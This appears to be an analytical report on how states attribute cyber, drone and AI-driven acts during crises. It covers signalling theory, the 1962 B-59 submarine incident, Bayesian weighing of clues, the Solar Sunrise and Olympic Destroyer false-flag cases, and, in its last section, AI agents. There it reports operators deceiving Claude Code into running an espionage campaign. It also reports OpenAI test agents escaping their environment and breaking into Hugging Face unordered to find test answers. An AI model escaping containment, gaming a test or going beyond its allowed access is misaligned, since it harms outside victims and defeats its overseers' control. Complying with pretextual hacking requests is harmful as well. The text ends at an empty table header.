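# Tracing cyber, drone and AI-driven acts to their authors in a crisis, and the law of armed conflict on signals sent by machines

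## What a signal needs in order to be understood, and what it means to attribute an act

In international politics, attributing an act means establishing who is behind it, whether it is a break-in on a military network, a drone over an air base, or a missile that comes down in a neighbouring country. Governments have always had to do this, but cyber tools, drones and AI have made it harder because each lets a state act from a distance without identifying itself. The stakes are highest in a crisis. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* takes this to mean a period of heightened tension and increased military activity before either side has launched an armed attack.

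Each government in a crisis wants to know what the other intends, and must judge mostly by what the other does. Both know this, so they also do things for the other to see. A signal is an act or statement meant to tell another state about one's intentions, resolve or status. Calling up reservists and pulling ships back from a blockade line are both signals.

### Why costly signals persuade

Signals are hard to trust because governments can bluff. A government that isn't ready to fight over an island has every reason to make the same threat as one that is, so the threat alone carries little information. The standard answer is the costly signal, which the other side believes because a bluffer would find it too expensive or risky to send.

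A toy calculation shows why cost makes a signal easier to believe. Suppose a government values the island at either 10 or 4, its rival cannot tell which, and the rival will give way if the government mobilises its army. If mobilising costs 6, a government that values the island at 10 gains 4 by doing it, while one that values it at 4 would lose 2. Only the first would mobilise, so the rival is right to believe that a government that mobilises values the island at 10. If mobilising costs 3, both would do it, and the rival still could not tell which it faced.

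Mobilising is the usual example of what the political scientist James Fearon called sinking costs, where the sender pays up front, whatever happens next. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasts this with tying hands, where the sender suffers only if it later backs down. A president who makes a public threat, for example, suffers for it at home only after retreating. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to work out how the United States could make its defence commitments believable. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon also noted that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not always operate in practice.

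In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more kinds. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. Reducible costs are ones the sender pays now and can recoup by carrying out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a threat more credible when the cost was high. When the cost was low, only reducible costs did better than a free signal. This matters for drones and network intrusions, which cost little compared with a mobilisation. They may still be costly signals because the sender risks war by using them, but the receiver has to see that the sender is taking that risk.

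All of this assumes that the receiver knows who sent the signal. A costly act is evidence about the state that took it, so a receiver who can't tell which state that was learns only that someone is determined. Tying hands works even less well, because a leader who denies the act has made no public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. The signal fails when the target itself is unsure who acted, but an operation kept secret from the public can still show resolve if the target privately works out who was behind it.

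Knowing the sender is not enough to understand a signal either. In May 2024, just after a new president took office in Taiwan, China held large military exercises around the island. Nobody doubted whose ships and aircraft they were. But *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that governments could plausibly read the exercises as political messaging, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war.

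### The practice depth charges of 27 October 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, a signal nearly went disastrously wrong even though its sender was never in doubt. Four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba on 1 October 1962. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Navy did not know this. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that on 23 October Defense Secretary Robert McNamara instructed the navy to signal the submarines to surface and identify themselves. The signal was a practice depth charge, an explosive the size of a hand grenade.

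The Americans tried to publish the code. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, reproduced the navy's notice, under which US forces would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" and a submarine that heard them should surface on an easterly course. The State Department sent the procedure to other governments, including the Soviet foreign ministry. The submarine commanders said in interviews decades later that they had never received it. But according to an undated chronology by the National Security Archive, which follows a book by a US Navy veteran of the crisis, Soviet headquarters passed the procedure to the boats on 25 October. Even in that account, the crew of the submarine B-59 at first took the signals for an attack.

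The destroyer Beale began signalling to the submarine B-59 with practice charges and sonar at 16:59 on 27 October and got no response. Half an hour later the destroyer Cony dropped five hand grenades. The submarine stayed down for more than three hours after that, without contact with Moscow. According to Leys, the heat on board reached 45 degrees Celsius. John Peterson, a US captain who took part in the hunt, later conceded that the charges might have sounded very different to the men inside it. B-59 surfaced at 20:50 with its batteries running low.

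Accounts also differ on what happened next, or just before. Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, recalled that under the bombardment the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, calmed him down. In the version that Leys retells, Arkhipov refused to give the consent that Soviet protocol required. The National Security Archive (2022) instead places the critical moment after the submarine surfaced. In its account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and automatic cannon fire. Thinking the war had begun, he called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and some equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and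 called the captain back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

The evidence for the torpedo order is second-hand. None of the people who described it was on the tower, and one, Ryurik Ketov, commanded a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he did not mention the order in his only public account, given in 1997. When Orlov first told the story, the other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order. There is better evidence that Savitsky mistook the American actions for an attack, since Arkhipov described a captain who was blinded and "could not even understand what was happening". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from eyewitness interviews and Russian sources that unreliable communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using a nuclear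 weapon.

Savitsky knew who was above the submarine. But the crew lacked the signaling code, or at least enough confidence in it to trust it under explosions, and they had no way to ask the Americans what the signals meant. Within minutes of the boat surfacing, Arkhipov could see that the aircraft were firing past it, not at it, and B-59 could signal back, telling the Americans to stop their provocations. The target of a drone or a piece of malicious code can't judge the sender's intent by watching in this way, or signal back.

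### The questions inside "who did it?"

Attributing an act involves several findings, and the evidence for one may be useless for another. In *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe*, a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn (2026) separate three questions about the drones seen over European airports and bases, a campaign they think very likely Russian. Their questions are the first three below, and a crisis raises three more.

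1. **Whose hardware or code is it?** Debris, components and reused software can answer this. Even a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target, may leave enough wreckage to identify the maker. But makers export, armies lose equipment, and code gets copied.

2. **Who launched it, and from where?** This takes radar tracks, intercepted communications, server records or a captured crew. The maker's name on a circuit board is little help.

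3. **Did a government direct it?** The launcher may be a proxy, meaning a person, group or company that acts for a state while leaving the state able to deny it. Edwards and colleagues add a warning for the analyst here. What looks like one campaign run from the top may be a collection of unconnected acts by rival intelligence services, another foreign power and petty criminals recruited over the messaging app Telegram.

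4. **What was it aimed at?** Jamming can push a drone off course, and malicious code can spread beyond the network its author had in mind. The place where the damage occurs is only a clue to the target.

5. **Did anyone mean it?** A missile can leave its launcher through a technical fault. An autonomous system, which selects and carries out actions without a further human command for each one, can do something that nobody ordered. So can an AI agent, an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools itself. People are bad at this question, because, as Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* observes, they tend to assume intention where there is none.

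6. **Which state is responsible in law?** The rules of state responsibility decide when conduct counts as the act of a state. A government can be deeply involved and still fall short of the legal test, or be responsible for something its leaders never wanted.

People use the word "attribution" for different parts of this list. Technical attribution identifies the machine or its maker. Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly blame another government, which it may put off for diplomatic reasons even when its analysts are sure. Legal attribution covers only the last question on the list.

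In the B-59 case, it was easy to establish that the ships were American, that American crews dropped the charges, and that they did so on orders from Washington. The crucial question was what the charges were for. With drones over a European port, the first questions are often the hard ones, and investigators may be unable to establish even whose drones they are. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem*, an issue brief on the incursions of autumn 2025, describes an airspace in which deliberate signals, routine military friction and civilian drones increasingly overlap.

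### How much a clue is worth when anyone could have planted it

Investigators seldom get proof. They get clues, and there is a rule for how far a clue should move them, which is Bayes' theorem written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the clue turned up, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the clue if the suspect did it, divided by the chance of finding it if the suspect did not.

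In a hypothetical standoff between states A and X, someone breaks into X's air-defence network and blinds a radar. X's analysts start at even odds that A did it. They then find a routine in the malicious code that also appeared in A's earlier operations. They estimate that A's operators leave this routine behind 60 per cent of the time, and that an unconnected intruder would use it 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30, so the odds that A did it rise from 1:1 to 30:1, and the probability rises from 50 to about 97 per cent.

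But suppose the routine has been on the open internet for years. Anybody could copy it to stage a false flag, an act made to look like someone else's work. Suppose also that, if A is innocent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the real culprit wants to frame A, and that such a culprit would plant the routine 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding the routine if A is innocent is now 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41. This makes the same match much weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.5, and the probability that A is guilty drops to 59 per cent.

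| What X's analysts assume | Chance of the clue if A did it | Chance of the clue if A did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would forge it | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 97% |
| 1 in 20 other culprits would want to frame A | 0.60 | 0.059 | 10 | 91% |
| Half of other culprits would want to frame A | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 59% |
| Half would, and A now cleans up more carefully | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 42% |

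In the last row the clue counts slightly in A's favour, because a careful A would have removed it. The table also shows how much depends on the probability that somebody wants to frame A. That probability is a political judgement and cannot be measured in a laboratory. It should be set higher in a crisis, when a third party may have a lot to gain from a war between A and X.

Adding more clues of the same kind does not help much. Analysts may multiply likelihood ratios only when the clues are independent, meaning that, for any given culprit, finding one clue makes finding the other no more likely. A forger who plants A's routine will probably also plant comments in A's language and set the timestamps to A's office hours. If the three always appear together, whoever is responsible, they count as about one clue. A clue that is hard to fake helps far more. Suppose X has intercepted A's operators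 discussing the break-in, and that such an intercept would turn up 10 per cent of the time if A were guilty and 0.5 per cent of the time if not, including cases where someone forged it. Its likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the probability of A's guilt from 59 per cent back up to 97.

The same comparison of likelihoods applies to judging purpose. On the conning tower of B-59, searchlights and gunfire were about as likely in an attack as in a rough attempt at signalling, so they should not have changed Savitsky's view much. Several hundred shells that all missed at close range were far more likely if the Americans were signalling than if they were attacking.

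Better evidence usually takes time, though, and governments act before they have it. The RSIS commentary argues that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it, because holding back can seem riskier than a limited precaution. The other side then has to interpret the precaution. Extra surveillance can look like target selection, and a deployment meant to keep options open can look like preparation for a strike.

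### How a misread act widens a conflict

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses a definition of escalation from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. Because only one participant needs to consider the threshold significant, the side that crosses it may not know that it is there.

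Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows because of an event nobody in authority intended. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, list technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over one's own forces as causes. They knew of no war that had begun by accident, though accidents had raised tension between states many times.

In inadvertent escalation, the act is deliberate, but it crosses a line its author did not know the other side had drawn. Shared equipment makes this easy to do. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The attacker may intend to disrupt only the system's conventional role, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

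In catalytic escalation, a third party's act sets two other states against each other. Johnson imagines a false-flag intrusion into a country's nuclear command system, which that country mistakes for the start of a first strike by its main rival. Many Cold War strategists thought catalytic war unworkable, but Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. There is still little real-world evidence for this. Johnson's companion article for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, cites a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defence ministry then said the report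 was fictitious.

All of these can look alike to the victim at first, but they call for different remedies. After an accident, the author can admit what happened, but the other side has to believe it. After an inadvertent crossing, the two governments need to find out where the line was. After a catalytic act, an honest denial from the wrongly accused state sounds just like a dishonest one, so only evidence about the real author helps.

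The categories overlap, as Johnson concedes, and the B-59 case fits more than one. The Americans dropped their charges on purpose but didn't know the submarine had a nuclear torpedo, so a torpedo fired in reply would have been inadvertent escalation. Joseph Bouchard, a naval officer who wrote a major study of the operations, thought the bigger danger was an accident, such as exhausted men launching a torpedo by mistake.

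### Which law applies before fighting starts

Two bodies of law bear on these events. The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs when a state may threaten or use force. Its core rules are in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or *jus in bello*, governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun, including which signals, such as a white flag, an enemy must be able to trust. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the conflict.

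The law on the use of force applies before fighting starts, but most of the law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict has begun. That can happen very quickly, since on a widely held view a single exchange of fire between the forces of two states is enough.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike before the other side's attack lands. Yoram Dinstein reads Article 51 as excluding preventive force, while Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first and perhaps decisive strike. Leys adopts a middle position, the Caroline standard, named after a ship at the centre of a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States. It allows a state to act first only when the need is "instant, overwhelming", and leaves no other means and no time to deliberate. Leys also considers whether the test should depend on the facts or on what the person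 deciding believed, a distinction that matters in a case like that of Savitsky, who wrongly believed that the war had started.

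## Two cyber intrusions that pointed to the wrong state: Solar Sunrise in 1998 and Olympic Destroyer in 2018

The captain of B-59 knew which navy was above him, but a person defending a computer network sees only connections from a machine that probably belongs to somebody else, and perhaps a program that the intruder left behind. The early clues pointed to Iraq in a major intrusion in 1998 and to North Korea in another in 2018, though neither state was involved. Investigators identified the real culprits both times. The 1998 case took them three and a half weeks. In the 2018 case, 32 months passed before governments officially named the culprit.

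### How investigators trace an intrusion

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into layers. Technical analysts ask how the intruder got in, operational analysts ask what kind of attack it was and what sort of attacker was behind it, and political leaders ask who is responsible and why. The answers tend to get less certain with each layer, because forensic traces can show how a program entered a network but not the motive. Attribution doesn't always start with the technical analysts, because an intelligence agency sometimes learns of an operation before any alarm goes off on the victim's network.

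Investigators usually begin by tracing the network route. Intruders seldom connect to a target directly. They break into one machine, use it to reach another, and attack from the last one in the chain, which is the only one that appears in the victim's logs. Investigators can read that machine's address within minutes, but tracing the whole chain can take weeks because they need records from each machine in turn, and each step may require a court order or a foreign government's help. An intruder who wants to appear to come from a particular country needs only one badly protected machine there.

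Analysts also compare malicious code with samples from earlier attacks. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, credits Google researchers with using this method to link the WannaCry ransomware to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. A match can turn up within hours or days, but interpreting it takes longer, because many hackers build on the same free tools and anyone can copy code from samples published by security companies.

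Malware often has to report to a server that somebody rented. Public records give some information about the renter within days, but investigators need the hosting company's cooperation to get a customer's name or payment details, which may take months or never happen. Framing another group through its servers is harder than copying its code, because the forger has to rent or hijack the same services the group uses. It is easier for attackers to hide their own infrastructure. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), describes how Volt Typhoon, a group with suspected links to the Chinese state, concealed its operations behind a network of hijacked home and office routers.

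Hacking groups have working habits, such as favourite tools, typical victims and regular hours. A forger can imitate these for one operation but will struggle to do so for years. Habits are therefore fairly good evidence, but only for analysts who have already followed the group through earlier operations. An AI agent running an intrusion may not keep regular hours.

Secret intelligence, such as an intercepted order, an informant's report or access to the attackers' own network, is the hardest evidence to fake, though a service that knows it is being overheard can stage a conversation. An agency that was already collecting such intelligence may identify the attackers at once, but one that starts in the middle of a crisis can hardly recruit a source inside a foreign service and may never find out who they were.

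Finally, a government has to decide whether to name anyone, which can take days or years. It can do so through a statement, sanctions or criminal charges. According to Hinck and Maurer's *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), the first US charges that explicitly alleged a foreign state's role in hacking came in 2014, against five officers of the Chinese army. Governments often have reasons to stay silent. An accusation can expose the source behind it, and *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* points out that a government that accuses another then faces pressure to act, which may discourage it from accusing anyone.

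### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

In early February 1998, analysts at the US Air Force's monitoring centre in San Antonio, Texas, noticed a series of break-ins that all exploited the same weakness in Solaris, an operating system common at US bases. The analysts were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, but the shared weakness made these stand out. The intrusions seemed to come from Harvard University, and later from institutions in Utah and Texas. The Air Force notified the FBI on 3 February, and the investigation became known as Solar Sunrise.

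The timing was alarming. Iraq had declared three sites off limits to UN weapons inspectors in January, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. The National Security Archive recounts that investigators then traced the intruders through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders had entered at least 11 military systems. All were unclassified, but CIA director George Tenet later told the Senate that they included logistics, administration and accounting systems that the armed forces needed to deploy. An enemy trying to slow an American strike might well have picked the same targets.

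Early in the search, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. The concern lasted, and an internal FBI memo of 18 February, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), recorded that the scale and timing of the break-ins had raised "major concerns" at the Pentagon.

Emirnet was a weaker clue than it looked. The trail also ran through Germany, France, Taiwan and Israel, where one of the intruders actually lived. A hacker who routes an attack through that many countries has a fair chance of including one that looks suspicious. Suppose that one country in ten would have looked like a link to Iraq. A hacker with no connection to Iraq who picked five countries at random would hit at least one of them 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Even if an Iraqi operation were certain to leave such a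 clue, its likelihood ratio would be only about 2.4.

The break-ins also didn't require a state's resources. The Solaris weakness was well known, and the Pentagon had told its administrators the previous December to fix it, but many hadn't.

Investigators sought nine court orders to trace the intruders. Meanwhile they kept them busy by blocking them from new systems and steering them towards ones they had already entered, where they could download worthless files. The investigators traced the activity to a house in Cloverdale, California. According to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive, agents searched the homes of two 16-year-old boys on 25 February, based partly on a court-ordered wiretap. Both boys confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about an Israeli teenager who had helped them, Ehud Tenenbaum, known online as "The Analyzer". US agents flew to Israel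 on 14 March, and a Justice Department report of 18 March recorded an arrest there.

The searches came 24 days after the first of the February intrusions and 22 days after the FBI learned of them. By then the crisis had eased, because UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had signed an inspections deal in Baghdad two days earlier.

Officials had suspected the truth much sooner. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week "we became convinced that it was probably hackers", although the overseas connections left officials unsure. At a press briefing on the day of the searches, Hamre said there was no evidence of a tie to Iraq but that it was too early to say who was responsible, according to the US defence department's transcript (DoD, 1998). So the Pentagon spent more than two weeks with a probable answer that it couldn't prove. If Clinton had needed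 to decide on retaliation in the first few days, he would have done so when the evidence was most misleading.

### Olympic Destroyer, February 2018

Nothing suggests that the teenagers meant to frame Iraq, but the people who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, did set out to frame someone. On 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony, malware reportedly knocked the Games' website offline, so that spectators couldn't print their tickets, and the wifi failed for reporters at the ceremony. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* adds that the malware also hit two resort hotels, a supplier of software to ski resorts, and the French IT company Atos. The malware included a wiper, which destroys files and backups.

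Security companies soon had too many suspects. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, by the security researchers of the network company Cisco, went through the evidence:

- **North Korea.** The malware checked for a file whose name resembled those in an attack on a Bangladeshi bank by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus. Like Bluenoroff's wiper, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. But descriptions of both features were public, so anybody could have copied them.
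- **China.** The company Intezer Labs found that 18.5 per cent of the code matched a password-stealing tool of the Chinese group APT3. That tool was itself built on Mimikatz, which is free to download. Intezer also found a function for making encryption keys that it had previously seen only from APT10, another Chinese group.
- **Russia.** The malware stole passwords and spread in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive attack of June 2017. Seven governments blamed NotPetya on Russia in 2018, as Levite, Lu, Perkovich and colleagues (2022) note in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*.

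The closest match was with North Korea, in a part of the file that few programmers look at. When someone builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, the linker, which joins the parts together, adds a short coded list of the tools used and how many parts each one produced. Analysts call this list the Rich header. Two files with the same Rich header were probably built in the same environment. On 13 February, analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that Olympic Destroyer's wiper had exactly the same Rich header as a Bluenoroff sample. According to Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* (2018), this "seemed too good to be true", so the analysts held off naming anyone and checked whether the header fitted the file.

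Somebody had copied the Bluenoroff header and put it into the Olympic Destroyer wiper. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft package of the late 1990s. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that package came out, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When the analysts built almost the same program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header.

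Kaspersky then found a copy whose header matched its contents, which suggests that the attackers had forgotten the disguise. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. If its timestamp is genuine, the attackers built it less than two hours after hitting the Pyeongchang hotels. They seem to have been in a hurry, because they had removed a 60-minute delay before shutdown. Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

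Proof of the forgery made North Korea a much less likely culprit, because Lazarus would have had little reason to paste its own old header into a program that it didn't fit. But it didn't show who the forger was, and it gave analysts good reason to distrust every other clue in the code, including the ones that pointed to Russia. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution "still an open question", but reported that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Sofacy is better known as Fancy Bear, and Western governments tie it to Russian military intelligence, the GRU.

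CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that on 19 October 2020 Britain publicly blamed the GRU for the attack. The same day, the US Justice Department announced charges against six GRU officers. They belonged to a different unit from Fancy Bear, so Kaspersky's clue had pointed to the correct agency but not to the hackers responsible. The announcement came two weeks before a US presidential election, but a Justice Department official denied any connection, saying "We charge the cases when they're ready to be charged," according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit*.

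US intelligence had reached its own conclusion long before. On 24 February 2018, 15 days after the attack, the Washington Post reported that unnamed US officials blamed the GRU and said it had tried to make the attack look North Korean. Cisco Talos published its list of contradictory clues at about the same time. The officials presumably had secret intelligence that Talos lacked, though they did not reveal their evidence.

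### How long governments take to name a culprit

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, records who attributes cyber incidents to whom, and when. In EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, some take 50 months or longer, and the average has fallen over time. These figures understate how long governments take, because the tracker includes reports by security companies, which account for most attributions from democracies, and claims of responsibility by the hackers themselves. Official statements and criminal charges usually come later. The tracker measures the delay from the start of the intrusion, which may be long before anyone notices it.

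Individual cases give a better idea of how governments perform. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes several recent ones in Europe. The attack on the satellite company Viasat is a useful comparison because it took place an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

| Target | Start | Official public attribution | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
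| Winter Olympics | 9 February 2018 | Britain and the US blame the GRU, 19 October 2020 | 32 months | CCDCOE |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | Western governments blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 11 weeks | ITPro |
| Czech foreign ministry | 2022 | Czech government blames China, 28 May 2025 | At least 29 months | Rottinger and colleagues |
| German air traffic control | August 2024 | Germany blames Russia, 2025 | At least 4 months | Rottinger and colleagues |
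| Norwegian dam | April 2025 | Norway's security police blame Russian hackers, August 2025 | About 4 months | Rottinger and colleagues |

Viasat should have been an easy case, because the suspect was obvious and Western governments had strong reasons to accuse it. The security company SentinelLabs named Russia in March. ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government, Viasat cyber attacks* says governments took longer because they need more confidence before they go public. The Czech case took far longer, which fits SWP's observation that governments have concentrated on attributing sabotage. Sabotage has visible effects and creates pressure for an answer, while a spy may remain in a network for years.

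Proxies delay attribution further. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic to take them offline, appeared in March 2022 and openly claimed its attacks, but analysts at first took it for a band of volunteers. Some 45 months later, in an advisory of 9 December 2025, the United States and its partners publicly assessed that an organisation working on behalf of the Kremlin had set it up. A proxy's links to a state can also be tangled. The same advisory traced Z-Pentest, which Rottinger and colleagues hold responsible for opening the Norwegian dam's water valve, to hackers who had left a GRU-linked group because they were unhappy with the GRU's funding.

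### Whether attribution is fast enough for a crisis

US officials have grown more confident about attribution. In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said the Pentagon had made significant advances in identifying the origins of attacks, and in 2015 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that most hackers could no longer assume they would stay hidden. A background paper by ORF America, a Washington think tank, argues that the remaining uncertainty concerns the links between hackers and governments more than the technology.

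Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not a problem that one either solves or doesn't. This is a narrower claim than the optimism often attributed to them. In their view, "attribution is what states make of it", because the result depends on the skill, time and money that a government puts in, and governments put in more when the damage is greater. A well-resourced state can therefore do much better than the technical evidence alone would suggest. The American leak about the Olympics, which came while private analysts were still unable to identify the attacker, supports this view.

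Their argument is much less reassuring about speed, because they think good attribution requires time, among other things. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. All the official attributions in the table took longer than that, as did the searches in California and the leak about the Olympics, which came on day 15.

One reply is that public dates show when governments choose to speak, and they may know much sooner. *Strategic Publicity* (Lee 2021), a Stanford thesis on US attributions from 2010 to 2020, offers some support for this. Lee found that relations with the accused state, domestic politics and earlier accusations by private companies had no systematic effect on timing. Two case studies suggested that the internal workings of the agencies involved mattered instead. If bureaucracy accounts for much of the delay, a president in a crisis could presumably bypass it and ask for the best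 available judgement. During Solar Sunrise, Hamre had a fairly good judgement of who was responsible within a week.

But the quality of a quick private judgement depends on what spies already have in place, which nobody can arrange once the crisis has begun. Such a judgement may also establish who the intruder is but not why they are there. SWP makes this point about Volt Typhoon, whose presence in American networks could serve either espionage or later sabotage. US intelligence concluded that the group was preparing for possible attacks, but technical evidence alone could not easily settle the question, because the group had not yet disrupted anything.

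A government that is sure who attacked it still has to convince others, such as allies whose help it wants or a rival that denies everything, and it often can't use its best evidence to do so. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. The governments mentioned evidence in only some of them and stated how confident they were in only a few. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* suggests that joint accusations can make up for undisclosed evidence. Joint accusations are rare, though. Rottinger and colleagues found none in 2025 for a specific incident against an EU member state.

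Mistakes by private analysts make it easier for a guilty state to deny an attack. Cisco Talos warned in 2018 that such a state could cite outside researchers' false conclusions in its defence. China has since tried a similar defence. According to SWP, two Chinese organisations twisted Western security companies' reports to argue that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, and Chinese officials repeatedly cited this argument as proof that the American accusations were disinformation.

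## Intrusions carried out by AI agents, with and without a human order

People picked the targets and did the hacking in Solar Sunrise and the attack on the Winter Olympics. AI agents have since taken over much of that work. In a September 2025 espionage campaign, which the AI company Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, people chose the targets and an agent did most of the remaining work. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government portal and a New York AI company, and nobody had ordered either intrusion.

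### An espionage campaign with little human labour

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

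Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the pace and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several per second, faster than any human team types. The percentage is rough because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

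Humans did only a small share of the work, but this makes little difference to intent. Somebody selected each target and approved each theft, so the campaign had an author in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic had strong evidence that Claude carried out the attacks, because it could see the accounts and the requests. In its report, the company called the group behind them Chinese state-sponsored, well resourced and professionally coordinated, but it didn't say what linked the group to China, so the strength of that evidence is unknown. It also didn't list any indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders use to search their own systems and compare an attacker with groups they already follow. Security researchers soon complained about the omission. The attackers' software would have been little help in identifying them anyway, because they relied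 overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional testers also use.

Anthropic may have had good grounds that it preferred not to publish. But outsiders have to take its word, much as they do when a government accuses another based on secret intelligence. The company detected the operation in mid-September, took ten days to map it, and publicly disclosed it about two months after detection.

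### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online repository where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered its production systems, collected credentials and moved through several internal server clusters over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company logged more than 17,000 events from a swarm of short-lived machines and concluded that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion. The company didn't know which model the agent used. Somebody might have tricked a commercial model into misbehaving, or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision.

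The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. They escaped the test environment and looked for the answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The company's later technical report adds that an unreleased research model did most of the hacking, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

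The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes from Hugging Face's later timeline of the attack in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers an early alert that OpenAI did not follow up far enough.

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
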